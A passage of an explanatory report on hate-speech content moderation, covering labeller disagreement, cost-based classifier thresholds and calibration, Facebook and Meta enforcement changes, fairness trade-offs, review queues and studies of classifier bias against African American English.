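They describe these as three interventions that all failed, but the first is ordinary majority-vote training, the baseline the other two were meant to improve on, so they tested only two interventions. The third method did worst on disputed posts, though it was less confident in its mistakes.

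The test was poorly suited to judging either repair. The researchers seem to have scored every model against the majority label, which would penalise a model for correctly predicting a minority's view. The majority label also depends partly on which labellers happen to be chosen. If 40 per cent of people would call a post hateful, three random labellers will produce a hateful majority about 35 per cent of the time. Even a model that predicted the public's views perfectly, and always gave the more common answer, would match the label on only about 65 per cent of such posts. As the researchers point out, averaging the separate predictors also discards much of the difference between them. They did not test jury learning, because HateXplain does not record labellers' demographics.

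The study also examined why labellers disagreed. HateXplain's labellers had highlighted the words that led them to their answers. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58 per cent had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same ones, so careless reading is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. But the overlap doesn't establish that the labellers held different values, although the study's title implies they did. People with an unclear definition of hate speech would also highlight the same words and then choose different labels. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines removed most disagreement of this kind.

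Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem must be fixed earlier, when people design the labelling task. They recommend replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, and recruiting more labellers from the communities that posts attack. They acknowledge that the second proposal would have people read slurs and threats against themselves for a living, and they make it conditional on fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support.

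### Does disagreement mean that there is no correct label?

Some researchers draw a more sweeping conclusion. Developers call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth", and the subtitle of *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls this an illusion. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) is more cautious, holding that there is often no ground truth, either because the task is unclear or because reasonable people who understand it have different opinions. The argument can be set out as follows:

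1. Labellers disagree about whether many posts are hateful.
2. In some of these cases, neither mistakes nor unclear instructions explain the disagreement.
3. If a post had a correct label, careful people who understood the question would agree on it.
4. So some posts have no correct label.

The first premise is true, but it applies to fewer cases than people sometimes suggest. Chen and Lee's respondents gave the same answer about removal on more than half of the comments, even though the dataset's makers had deliberately included many that people were likely to dispute. The argument therefore cannot show that labels in general are arbitrary.

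The second premise is harder to establish. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so random slips cannot be the whole explanation. But an unclear instruction also produces disagreement that more ratings will not remove, and *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats such cases as noise that researchers should fix by improving the task. The survey by Appel and colleagues supports the premise better, since many participants accepted the same facts and answered a fairly clear question.

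Researchers can also test the premise statistically. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends checking whether labellers' answers behave like imperfect measurements of one underlying quantity or fall into several coherent patterns. This helps distinguish random error from systematic difference, but the check cannot show which pattern is right. Even a single shared pattern could be wrong, because all the labellers could share a prejudice.

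Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, will reject the third premise. The experts who re-examined Douglas's slides of rats' livers disagreed about how many animals had cancer, but nobody concludes from this that there was no correct number. Educated people also once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, and most people now think that the question had an answer, which slavery's defenders got wrong. Realists can often explain such errors as the result of self-interest or ignorance of what the victims went through.

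Opponents of realism can reply that the two examples differ because pathologists know what a tumour is and what further evidence would help, while two people who fully agree about what a comment's writer meant and how it affected readers may still disagree about whether it is hateful. Persistent disagreement among well-informed people is some evidence that there is no correct answer, but it isn't proof, because well-informed people can still weigh things badly.

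A company can avoid much of this dispute because it usually needs to know whether a post breaks its policy, not whether the post is hateful in a deeper sense. Under Facebook's rules in 2017, the correct label for an attack on "black children" was "permitted", however many people found the rule appalling. Where a policy is silent, there may be no correct label until someone extends the policy, as the editor did when answering the engineers' questions about threats. The policy would have this gap even if every labeller guessed the same way.

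It is difficult to hold both that a post has no correct label and that the majority labelled it wrongly, though people who say the first often add the second. If there is no correct label, the immigrant families in the library example are no more correct than their neighbours, and they can only complain that the vote treated them unfairly. That may be a good complaint, but it calls for a fairer procedure instead of better-informed labellers.

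### What the people under attack know

The claim that the majority is wrong is strongest when the targeted people know something that others do not. *When the Majority is Wrong* notes that members of a targeted group often disagree with the majority and may have relevant experience or know the context better. Gordon and colleagues similarly suggest that LGBTQ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general public. In the library example, the immigrant families recognise "those families" as a phrase people have used against them for years. If the other labellers learned this, many might change their answers, so part of the apparent difference in values was a difference in knowledge.

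This is a good reason to ask targeted people, and sometimes to give their answers extra weight. But it supports trusting them about what a phrase means and how much it hurts more than it supports letting them alone decide what others may say. A councillor knows better than anyone how it feels when strangers call her a moron, yet few readers would want councillors to fill most of the jury that decides which insults to councillors stay up. The immigrant families have a stronger claim than the councillor, because they hold no power over the people who write about them and did not choose a public role. These are moral reasons to give them more seats, and they would apply even if the families knew nothing that their neighbours did not.

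Group membership is also only a rough guide to what any one person thinks. When Gordon and colleagues let their model use only labellers' demographic groups, and not their individual histories, its average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. For example, some members of a community use reclaimed slurs among themselves without contempt, while others never want to hear them. An editor who reserves five seats for a community therefore still has to consider which of its members will fill them.

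## Thresholds and the price of each kind of error

The classifier gives each comment a score, and someone at the newspaper has to choose the score at which the classifier holds a comment. Rudner argued that such choices depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the score is a probability, the newspaper can calculate the threshold from how bad the two mistakes would be.

### From costs to a threshold

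Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, cFP the cost of wrongly flagging a permitted comment, and cFN the cost of missing one that breaks the rule. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the newspaper holds the comment, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × cFP. If it publishes the comment, the expected cost is *p* × cFN. Holding the comment is therefore cheaper when:

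(1 − *p*) × cFP < *p* × cFN

Adding *p* × cFP to both sides gives cFP < *p* × (cFP + cFN). Dividing by the bracket gives the rule, which appears in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001):

flag when *p* > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| Judgment about the mistakes | cFP | cFN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A wrongful flag is nine times worse | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
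| A miss is four times worse | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

One editor could reasonably use more than one of these thresholds. She might delete insults only if they score above 0.9 but hold possible threats for a moderator if they score 0.2 or higher, because a wrongful deletion is worse than a short delay and a missed threat is worse than a missed insult.

AI developers who screen requests to a chatbot can do the same calculation with more extreme numbers. Suppose a developer judges that helping one person make a nerve agent would be 999 times worse than refusing one chemistry student. The threshold is then 0.001, so the chatbot will refuse a request that is 99.8 per cent likely to be innocent.

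Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrongful flag is compared with a miss, even if the editor thinks nobody can quantify harm to free speech or the harm of fear. Setting the threshold at *t* means treating a wrongful flag as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss, so an editor who picks 0.8 because it looks sensible is acting as if wrongful flags were four times as bad.

A more reasonable objection is that harms should not be added up in this way at all. The formula treats fifty wrongful flags as equally bad whether they affect fifty readers or one reader fifty times. An editor who finds that unacceptable could limit how often the software may hold one person's comments, or what share of permitted comments it may hold overall, but choosing the limit would be another value judgment.

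### When a score is not a probability

The formula only works if scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 per cent of comments scoring 0.7 break the rule, and likewise for other scores. A classifier can rank comments very well without being calibrated. If an engineer halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, checked Perspective's calibration on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. Five trained labellers used Jigsaw's definition of toxicity to judge each of 1,000 tweets, spread evenly over the range of scores. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.90, but a tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 20 per cent chance of being judged toxic by a majority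 of the labellers.

An editor who set a threshold of 0.7 for these tweets would be treating a miss as four times as bad as a wrongful flag, because a score of 0.7 on them corresponds to a true probability of 0.2. If she took the score for a true probability, she might think she was treating a wrongful flag as a little more than twice as bad as a miss.

Jigsaw's scaling of the scores probably explains part of this. Hartmann and colleagues report, from Jigsaw's technical documentation, that it normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Among comments scoring 0.8 in such a dataset, toxic ones would outnumber non-toxic ones by four to one. If only 10 per cent of a newspaper's comments are toxic, there are nine non-toxic comments for every toxic one. If the comments otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, the odds that one scoring 0.8 is toxic fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability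 of about 0.31. If only 1 per cent are toxic, the probability is about 0.04.

A newspaper can correct for this by labelling a sample of its own comments and working out how often comments with each score are labelled toxic. Vidgen and colleagues did so with 80 per cent of their tweets and tested the result on the rest. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predictions and outcomes, fell from 0.25 to 0.06, where 0 is perfect. But the calibrated scores depend on who labels the sample and how the newspaper combines their labels. One of the study's five labellers found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103.

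The developer may already have built the relative seriousness of different mistakes into the score, as Karaca's bank did by penalising one kind more heavily during training. If a supplier trains its software to treat a miss as four times worse than a wrongful flag, a comment with a true 20 per cent chance of breaking the rule will score about 0.5. An editor who doesn't know this and sets the threshold at 0.2 will apply the weighting twice, and will hold comments with as little as a 6 per cent chance of breaking the rule.

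Scores can also change after an editor has set a threshold. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers or a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues consider the retraining justified because slurs and coded language change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test language models. The opening of each sentence is the prompt, which the model has to continue. In 2020 Perspective scored about 22,000 prompts above 0.5, the usual cutoff for "toxic".

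When the researchers scored the same prompts again in February 2023, about 10,000 had dropped below the cutoff and 232 had risen above it. They report a net fall of 49 per cent, but their table shows a fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46 per cent. The dataset probably exaggerates how much more lenient Perspective had become. Its makers had deliberately included 25,000 sentences with high scores, and a new version that scored text differently but was no more lenient overall would still tend to lower more of those scores than it raised.

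The new scores also changed the results of HELM, a benchmark that compared 37 language models. Rescoring the same text moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 35th to 23rd place for low toxicity. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore all their texts instead of reusing old scores. Newspapers that used Perspective will face a similar problem when it closes, because a threshold of 0.8 may be much stricter or more lenient in their next tool.

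### Facebook's different treatment of different targets

In 2020 Facebook changed how it enforced its ban on hate speech but not what the ban covered, as Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (2020). Internal documents showed that the company had scored types of attack by how much harm it thought they did. Its software would now prioritize removing "Gay people are disgusting" over "Men are pigs". Contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans still broke the rules and users could still report them, but the software stopped deleting them automatically, which meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

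In the formula, Facebook had lowered the weight of a miss for some targets. In an invented example, a wrongful deletion has a weight of 1. If a missed attack on gay people has a weight of 4 and a missed insult to men has a weight of 1/9, the threshold for deleting the attack is 0.2 and the threshold for deleting the insult is 0.9.

The Washington Post later described the research behind the change, in which Facebook asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten they judged worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and the other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. But according to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90 per cent of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. The software was better at finding common phrases such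 as "men are pigs" than rarer and more harmful attacks. Although Facebook's rules treated all races and both sexes alike, their enforcement mostly protected groups that users thought were in less danger.

The researchers proposed that the software automatically remove only direct threats against anyone and hate speech targeting Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. Facebook's leaders rejected this in February 2020, objecting that it protected too few groups. The software would no longer automatically delete attacks on women or Mexicans, for example. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist. The leaders did approve the plan's proposal to stop automatically deleting attacks on white people, men and Americans.

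The objection about women and Mexicans is a good one, but it is a reason to add groups to the list rather than drop it. The part Facebook adopted also doesn't by itself catch more attacks on anyone else. Its main benefit was probably fewer wrongful deletions, because people who describe racism often mention white people. Lace Watkins, who ran a Facebook page about anti-racism, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she had learned not to type the word "white" when discussing racism, because the software would often remove what she wrote. The harm from wrongful flags therefore includes what people stop writing, as well as the posts they lose.

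Facebook could reasonably hold that some attacks do more harm than others, but publishing one rule for all groups and enforcing it with different, unpublished priorities is harder to defend. A man who read the policy would have expected the software to treat "Men are pigs" like any other violation, and he could not have learned otherwise until journalists obtained the documents.

### Meta's demand for more confidence

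In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. In a video transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Mark Zuckerberg called this "a trade-off": Meta would catch less bad content but would wrongly remove fewer people's posts and accounts. For less serious violations, Meta would also wait until a user had seen and reported a post before acting.

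In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* stated that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since the previous quarter. Meta had raised thresholds, turned off some systems that made too many mistakes, and required more than one review before some removals. In August, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction at more than 75 per cent.

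Over the first quarter, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, an increase of about 15 per cent between the midpoints. Meta attributed this to a spike in March, so the thresholds may have had little to do with it. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from the same starting range to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

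These figures suggest that Meta avoided many wrongful removals with only a small increase in harmful content, but they are incomplete. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its software is no more accurate, and Meta reported removing less in many policy areas. The mistakes were counted in the United States, while the prevalence figures seem to cover all of Facebook, which would hide much of any change in the United States. Meta had also just loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and posts that the new rules permit don't count as violations in the prevalence figures.

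Precision is a better guide to accuracy than the number of mistakes. Meta's earlier estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of its removals were mistakes implies a precision of 80 to 90 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026 they were about 91 and 92 per cent respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If these figures are comparable with the first estimate, precision improved, but by much less than the fall in American mistakes might suggest.

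Meta also said in its third-quarter report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. This is consistent with a precision of 90 per cent, because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of all posts. The 0.1 per cent figure is reassuring to someone about to post a holiday photo, but precision matters more to someone whose post Meta has just removed, since about one removal in ten is a mistake.

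Even these measurements depend on labels. Meta has people check samples of its decisions, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. In the third quarter of 2025 it reported that bullying on Facebook had risen again, and attributed this largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether users saw more bullying or reviewers recognised more of it.

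### What thresholds and reviewers can achieve

Tonneau and colleagues, a group of independent researchers, studied the same trade-off by testing classifiers on tweets their labellers had marked, all from a single day in September 2022. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall (the share of rule-breaking posts a classifier catches). GPT-5.1, a more recent language model from OpenAI, had high recall but very low precision.

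Hate speech is hard for classifiers to detect partly because it is rare. Labellers found that about 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, averaged across languages. The best classifiers for each language placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 per cent of scores. Flagging that top 3.2 per cent in a million tweets would produce 32,000 flags, and more than 95 per cent of them would be wrong because only about 1,450 of the flagged tweets would be hateful. Raising the threshold still left many mistakes. In the top 0.5 per cent of scores, 38 per cent of tweets were offensive but not hateful, which Twitter allowed. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

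The same scores are much more useful for deciding which tweets moderators should read first. A moderator who reads the 3.2 per cent of tweets with the highest scores finds about half of the hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who reviewed tweets in order of a score that combined predicted hatefulness with early engagement, such as likes and replies. They used engagement to estimate how many people would see a tweet.

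With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of exposure to hate speech across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The researchers estimated costs assuming a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure in English would cost about 1.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10 per cent under Britain's Online Safety Act. In German it would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. For all eight languages, the cost would be 7.9 per cent of revenue.

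Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how companies spend their money, not because of technical limits. That seems to explain much of the gap in enforcement. Only about 20 per cent of the hateful tweets they studied were gone five months after being posted. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to disappear, and adult content 17 points more likely, but they found no clear difference for hate speech. Twitter may have considered missing a scam worse than missing hate speech, though scams may also be easier to recognise.

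The simulation doesn't show how much a platform ought to spend. A cost below the maximum fine is affordable, but whether less hate speech is worth 1.3 per cent of revenue is a value judgment. A company will also weigh the fine only if it expects a regulator to impose it. The number of moderators sets a threshold too, even if nobody chooses a score. If a platform has enough moderators to review 10,000 tweets a day, its threshold is the score of the 10,000th highest-scoring tweet. Those moderators would also disagree about some of the tweets, as the study's labellers did.

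### Why fairness leaves the threshold open

Fairness between groups cannot replace weighing harms when setting a threshold, because fairness criteria compare groups with one another and do not determine how strict the system should be overall. A classifier that flags nothing satisfies a requirement for equal error rates, since its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 100 per cent for every group. The same requirement can also be met with a false positive rate of 1 per cent for every group or 10 per cent for every group.

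The criteria also conflict with one another, and Chouldechova's formula shows by how much. Suppose a classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.8 for two groups of authors. Labellers have marked 10 per cent of the first group's posts as violations and 30 per cent of the second group's. The false positive rates must then be:

first group: 0.1/0.9 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.022

second group: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.086

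With 1,000 posts from each group, the numbers are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled violations | 100 | 300 |
| Violations flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Permitted posts | 900 | 700 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The argument for *equal precision* is that a flag is equally likely to be correct for either group. Moderators can then trust flags on both groups equally, and neither group can complain that the evidence against its flagged members is weaker. The argument for *equal false positive rates* is that authors who follow the rules should face the same risk of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. The software is nearly four times as likely to flag a permitted post from the second group as one from the first, and the post's author can't control how often other members of the group break the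 rules.

There is also a case for using one threshold for everyone. If the scores are calibrated for both groups, equally strong evidence then leads to the same decision in either group. A single threshold also results in the least total harm, provided that each kind of mistake is equally bad in both groups. With the same software, the editor could raise the second group's threshold to reduce its false positive rate to 2.2 per cent, but the software would then miss more of that group's violations. If members of that group mostly talk to one another, they would also read most of the abuse it missed.

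Which criterion matters most depends largely on what happens after a post is flagged. If the software deletes flagged posts and bans people who collect several flags, an author who is flagged despite following the rules has a serious complaint, and equal false positive rates matter more. If a moderator checks every flag within minutes, a mistaken flag does the author less harm, and equal precision helps because the moderator will not learn to trust unreliable flags.

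Mistaken labels can also hide how unequal the error rates are. Suppose 100 of the 300 posts labelled as violations in the second group were really permitted, and the software flagged 80 of those 100. It would then have wrongly flagged 140 of the group's 800 permitted posts, or 17.5 per cent. An audit that used the same labels would still give a rate of 8.6 per cent.

### Choosing what a person will review

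A newspaper that leaves doubtful comments to a moderator must first decide which comments are doubtful. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) distinguishes comments that people disagree about from comments where an automatic decision risks a serious mistake. Software that sends its least confident decisions to a moderator may find one kind and miss the other.

Yadav tested an unnamed cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from a public dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. The model's confidence was almost unrelated to how much the raters disagreed. When Yadav used low confidence to pick out the most disputed quarter of comments, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. For example, the model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96 per cent probability of being toxic, but only 59 per cent of raters called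 it toxic.

Yadav overstates a correlation of only −0.04 by warning that a model's confidence can be "anti-correlated" with human disagreement. Perspective and other specialised toxicity classifiers didn't have this problem. They were less confident about disputed comments, although most of them had trained on the same dataset. Yadav partly fixed the problem in the cheap model by asking it six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and measuring how undecided its answers were. This raised the AUC to 0.75, but on a separate hate speech dataset it was only 0.52.

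Even a model that knew exactly how many people would object could not settle which comments a moderator should see. In Yadav's main example, a miss costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. The threshold for removal is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17. A review is worth its cost only if the better automatic decision has an expected cost above 0.5:

| Share of raters who call the comment toxic | Better automatic decision | Expected cost | Is review worth 0.5? |
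|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Publish | 0.25 | No |
| 17% | Either | 0.83 | Yes |
| 40% | Remove | 0.60 | Yes |
| 50% | Remove | 0.50 | No gain |
| 60% | Remove | 0.40 | No |

With these costs, a moderator should see comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of raters call toxic. The software should automatically remove a comment that 60 per cent call toxic, even though the other 40 per cent see nothing wrong with it. This follows only if we treat the share of raters who object as the probability of a mistake. Yadav acknowledges that an even split may reflect a conflict of values instead of a 50 per cent chance of error. An editor who thinks that commenters deserve a human decision whenever the community is divided will want a moderator to see such comments, even if that costs more.

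The choice of labellers can also change how a comment is handled. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the newspaper's pool called the comment about "those families" hateful, so under Yadav's costs a moderator would review it. If the newspaper drew half its labellers from the targeted community, the share would be 62.5 per cent, and the software would remove the comment without a moderator reading it.

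The order in which moderators read comments can also favour some victims over others. Tonneau and colleagues' simulation puts popular tweets near the front, which reduces total exposure, but a threat that only its target has read may wait a long time. Meta uses language models to take posts out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule, so that reviewers can concentrate on likelier violations. If those models resemble the one Yadav tested, some posts that many users would have called hateful will go unreviewed.

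## Audits of dialect bias

When labellers misread one group's posts, classifiers learn the misreading, and an audit that relies on the same labels will not detect it. In 2019 two research teams published evidence that this was happening to posts in African American English (AAE). The dialect has its own grammar and idioms. "He be working", for example, means that he works regularly, and "I saw his ass yesterday" means much the same as "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the AAE version of the second remark a toxicity score of 95 per cent and the other version 6 per cent.

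### Inferring dialect from words

Twitter users rarely state their race, so both teams relied on software that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with known locations. Blodgett's team matched each tweet to census figures on the racial and ethnic makeup of the surrounding neighbourhood, and the software learned which words were associated with Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Given a new tweet, it estimates how much of the wording is typical of each group. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) notes that tweets with high scores for Black wording also had the spellings and grammar that linguists associate with AAE.

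The estimate roughly indicates a tweet's dialect, but it indicates the author's race less reliably. Many African Americans use AAE only in some settings or not at all, and other people use it too. Among tweets whose authors had stated their race in a survey, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE estimate and the author being African American.

### Accurate according to the labels

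Sap and colleagues mainly examined two datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first, released in 2017, contains 25,000 tweets found by searching Twitter for terms from a list of hate speech. Labellers called 77 per cent of them offensive. The second, from 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets, of which labellers called 27 per cent abusive.

Labellers were more likely to call a tweet "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35) the more its wording resembled AAE. The researchers tested every word in turn by removing all tweets that contained it, and these correlations hardly changed. Hate speech labels, by contrast, had almost no correlation with AAE in the first dataset (−0.06). In the second, the correlation was 0.14, and it fell to 0.05 when the researchers removed tweets containing one spelling of the n-word.

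The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its mistakes on AAE tweets and on "white-aligned" tweets, whose wording the software linked to white residents:

| Training data | Tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset ("offensive") | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 2018 dataset ("abusive") | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% |
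| | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% |

The last column gives the share of tweets each classifier flagged among those that labellers had *not* put in the category. The first classifier flagged nearly half of these tweets in AAE, yet it was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones. This is possible because labellers had called so many of the AAE tweets offensive. If they had called 900 of 1,000 AAE tweets offensive, a classifier that wrongly flagged 46 of the other 100 and missed 11 of the 900 would make 57 mistakes and be 94.3 per cent accurate.

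Both figures also depend on the labels being correct. If labellers wrongly marked some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the classifier's flags on those tweets would count as correct, so its real false positive rate could be higher than 46.3 per cent. A company that checked only accuracy might conclude that its software worked especially well for AAE speakers.

Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, and white-aligned tweets 18.5 per cent. In the survey dataset, where authors had stated their race, the averages were 20.0 per cent for African American authors and 13.5 per cent for white authors.

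Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. So although Perspective scored some AAE phrases far too high, its average score for ordinary tweets differed only slightly by dialect.

### Telling labellers the dialect

Sap and colleagues next tested whether labellers would judge AAE tweets differently if they knew more about them. They collected five answers per tweet for 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions. Some crowdworkers saw only the tweet, others also saw its estimated dialect, and others saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" about AAE tweets:

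| What labellers saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the first figure, but only the author's likely race significantly reduced the second. The researchers describe this as reducing bias, which assumes the new answers were better.

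Some of the labels were probably mistakes. A labeller who takes "his ass" for a vulgar insult has misunderstood the sentence, and learning that it is in AAE may correct the mistake. Such a correction improves accuracy under any policy, as explaining a foreign idiom would.

But besides identifying the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words "are considered harmless in African American English", which came close to giving them the answer. The first question also asked whether a tweet could offend *anyone*. A stranger who dislikes swearing may take offence whatever the author's dialect, so some workers who changed their answers had probably switched from judging words by the standards of a general audience to judging them by those of the speaker's community.

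There are good reasons for that norm. People talking to friends in their own dialect shouldn't have to satisfy strangers, and the "general audience" in a labelling project is often just whoever accepted the work. About three-quarters of the workers in this experiment were white. A newspaper whose comments reach a whole town has more reason to consider how outsiders will read them, but it would then have to explain why AAE speakers should do most of the adjusting. Someone has to choose the norm, and the experiment doesn't show which one is right.

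Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A follow-up experiment could tell one group of labellers what a phrase means, without calling it harmless, and tell another group only the author's dialect. Hiring more Black labellers might change the labels less than expected, because Black and white participants in the later survey *Annotators with Attitudes* did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts.

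### Five datasets, one direction

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to a few datasets. They trained a classifier, based on counts of words and short phrases, on each of five labelled Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues mainly used. They ran all five classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned language.

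| Dataset and label | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 dataset, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 dataset, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 2018 dataset, hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 2018 dataset, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

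The only label that classifiers gave significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and the classifier trained on that dataset rarely used it. Although feminist and anti-racist activists annotated the Waseem dataset, the classifier trained on it labelled AAE tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

To see how much of the difference came from particular words, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a", and then only tweets that contained "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. For tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 65 per cent of white-aligned tweets and 58 per cent of AAE tweets as hate speech. The largest remaining gap was for tweets with "bitch", where the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labelled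 7.4 per cent of AAE tweets and 2.7 per cent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

These two words explain only part of the difference. The n-word spelling appeared in 2.25 per cent of AAE tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled nearly every tweet containing either word as hateful or offensive, whoever wrote it, so the words can account for at most about 3.3 percentage points of the difference between the two groups' flagging rates. That difference was 13.8 points (22.2 per cent against 8.4), so about three-quarters of it must come from other features of the tweets.

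*How AI Fails* (2025) found a similar bias in an open toxicity model called toxic-bert and attributes it to training data with too little AAE. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset showed the largest disparities of the five, even though AAE was over-represented in that dataset. Davidson and colleagues point out that the search terms picked out many AAE tweets. Most of the AAE tweets in the dataset were labeled "offensive".

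### Swearing or grammar?

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, looked for the linguistic features responsible for the bias. They trained more modern classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's software rated at least 90 per cent likely to be AAE. In about 6,000 tweets, they were able to replace swear words with milder words of similar meaning. This reduced the share that the classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Four types of AAE grammar, such as its auxiliary verbs, made little difference.

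Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word test and broadly confirmed the result, but found that the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements. Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools on tweets, YouTube data and two sets of spoken interviews. Most tools were still biased against AAE expressions after the researchers adjusted for grammar, word types and overall meaning.

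Swearing and grammar are also hard to separate. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" is effectively a pronoun meaning "him". A developer could reduce the disparity by making the classifier give less weight to swearing, but that would change the policy, because the classifier would also treat white people's swearing more leniently. If the site's rule prohibits contempt but not profanity, the change would also make the classifier follow the rule more closely.

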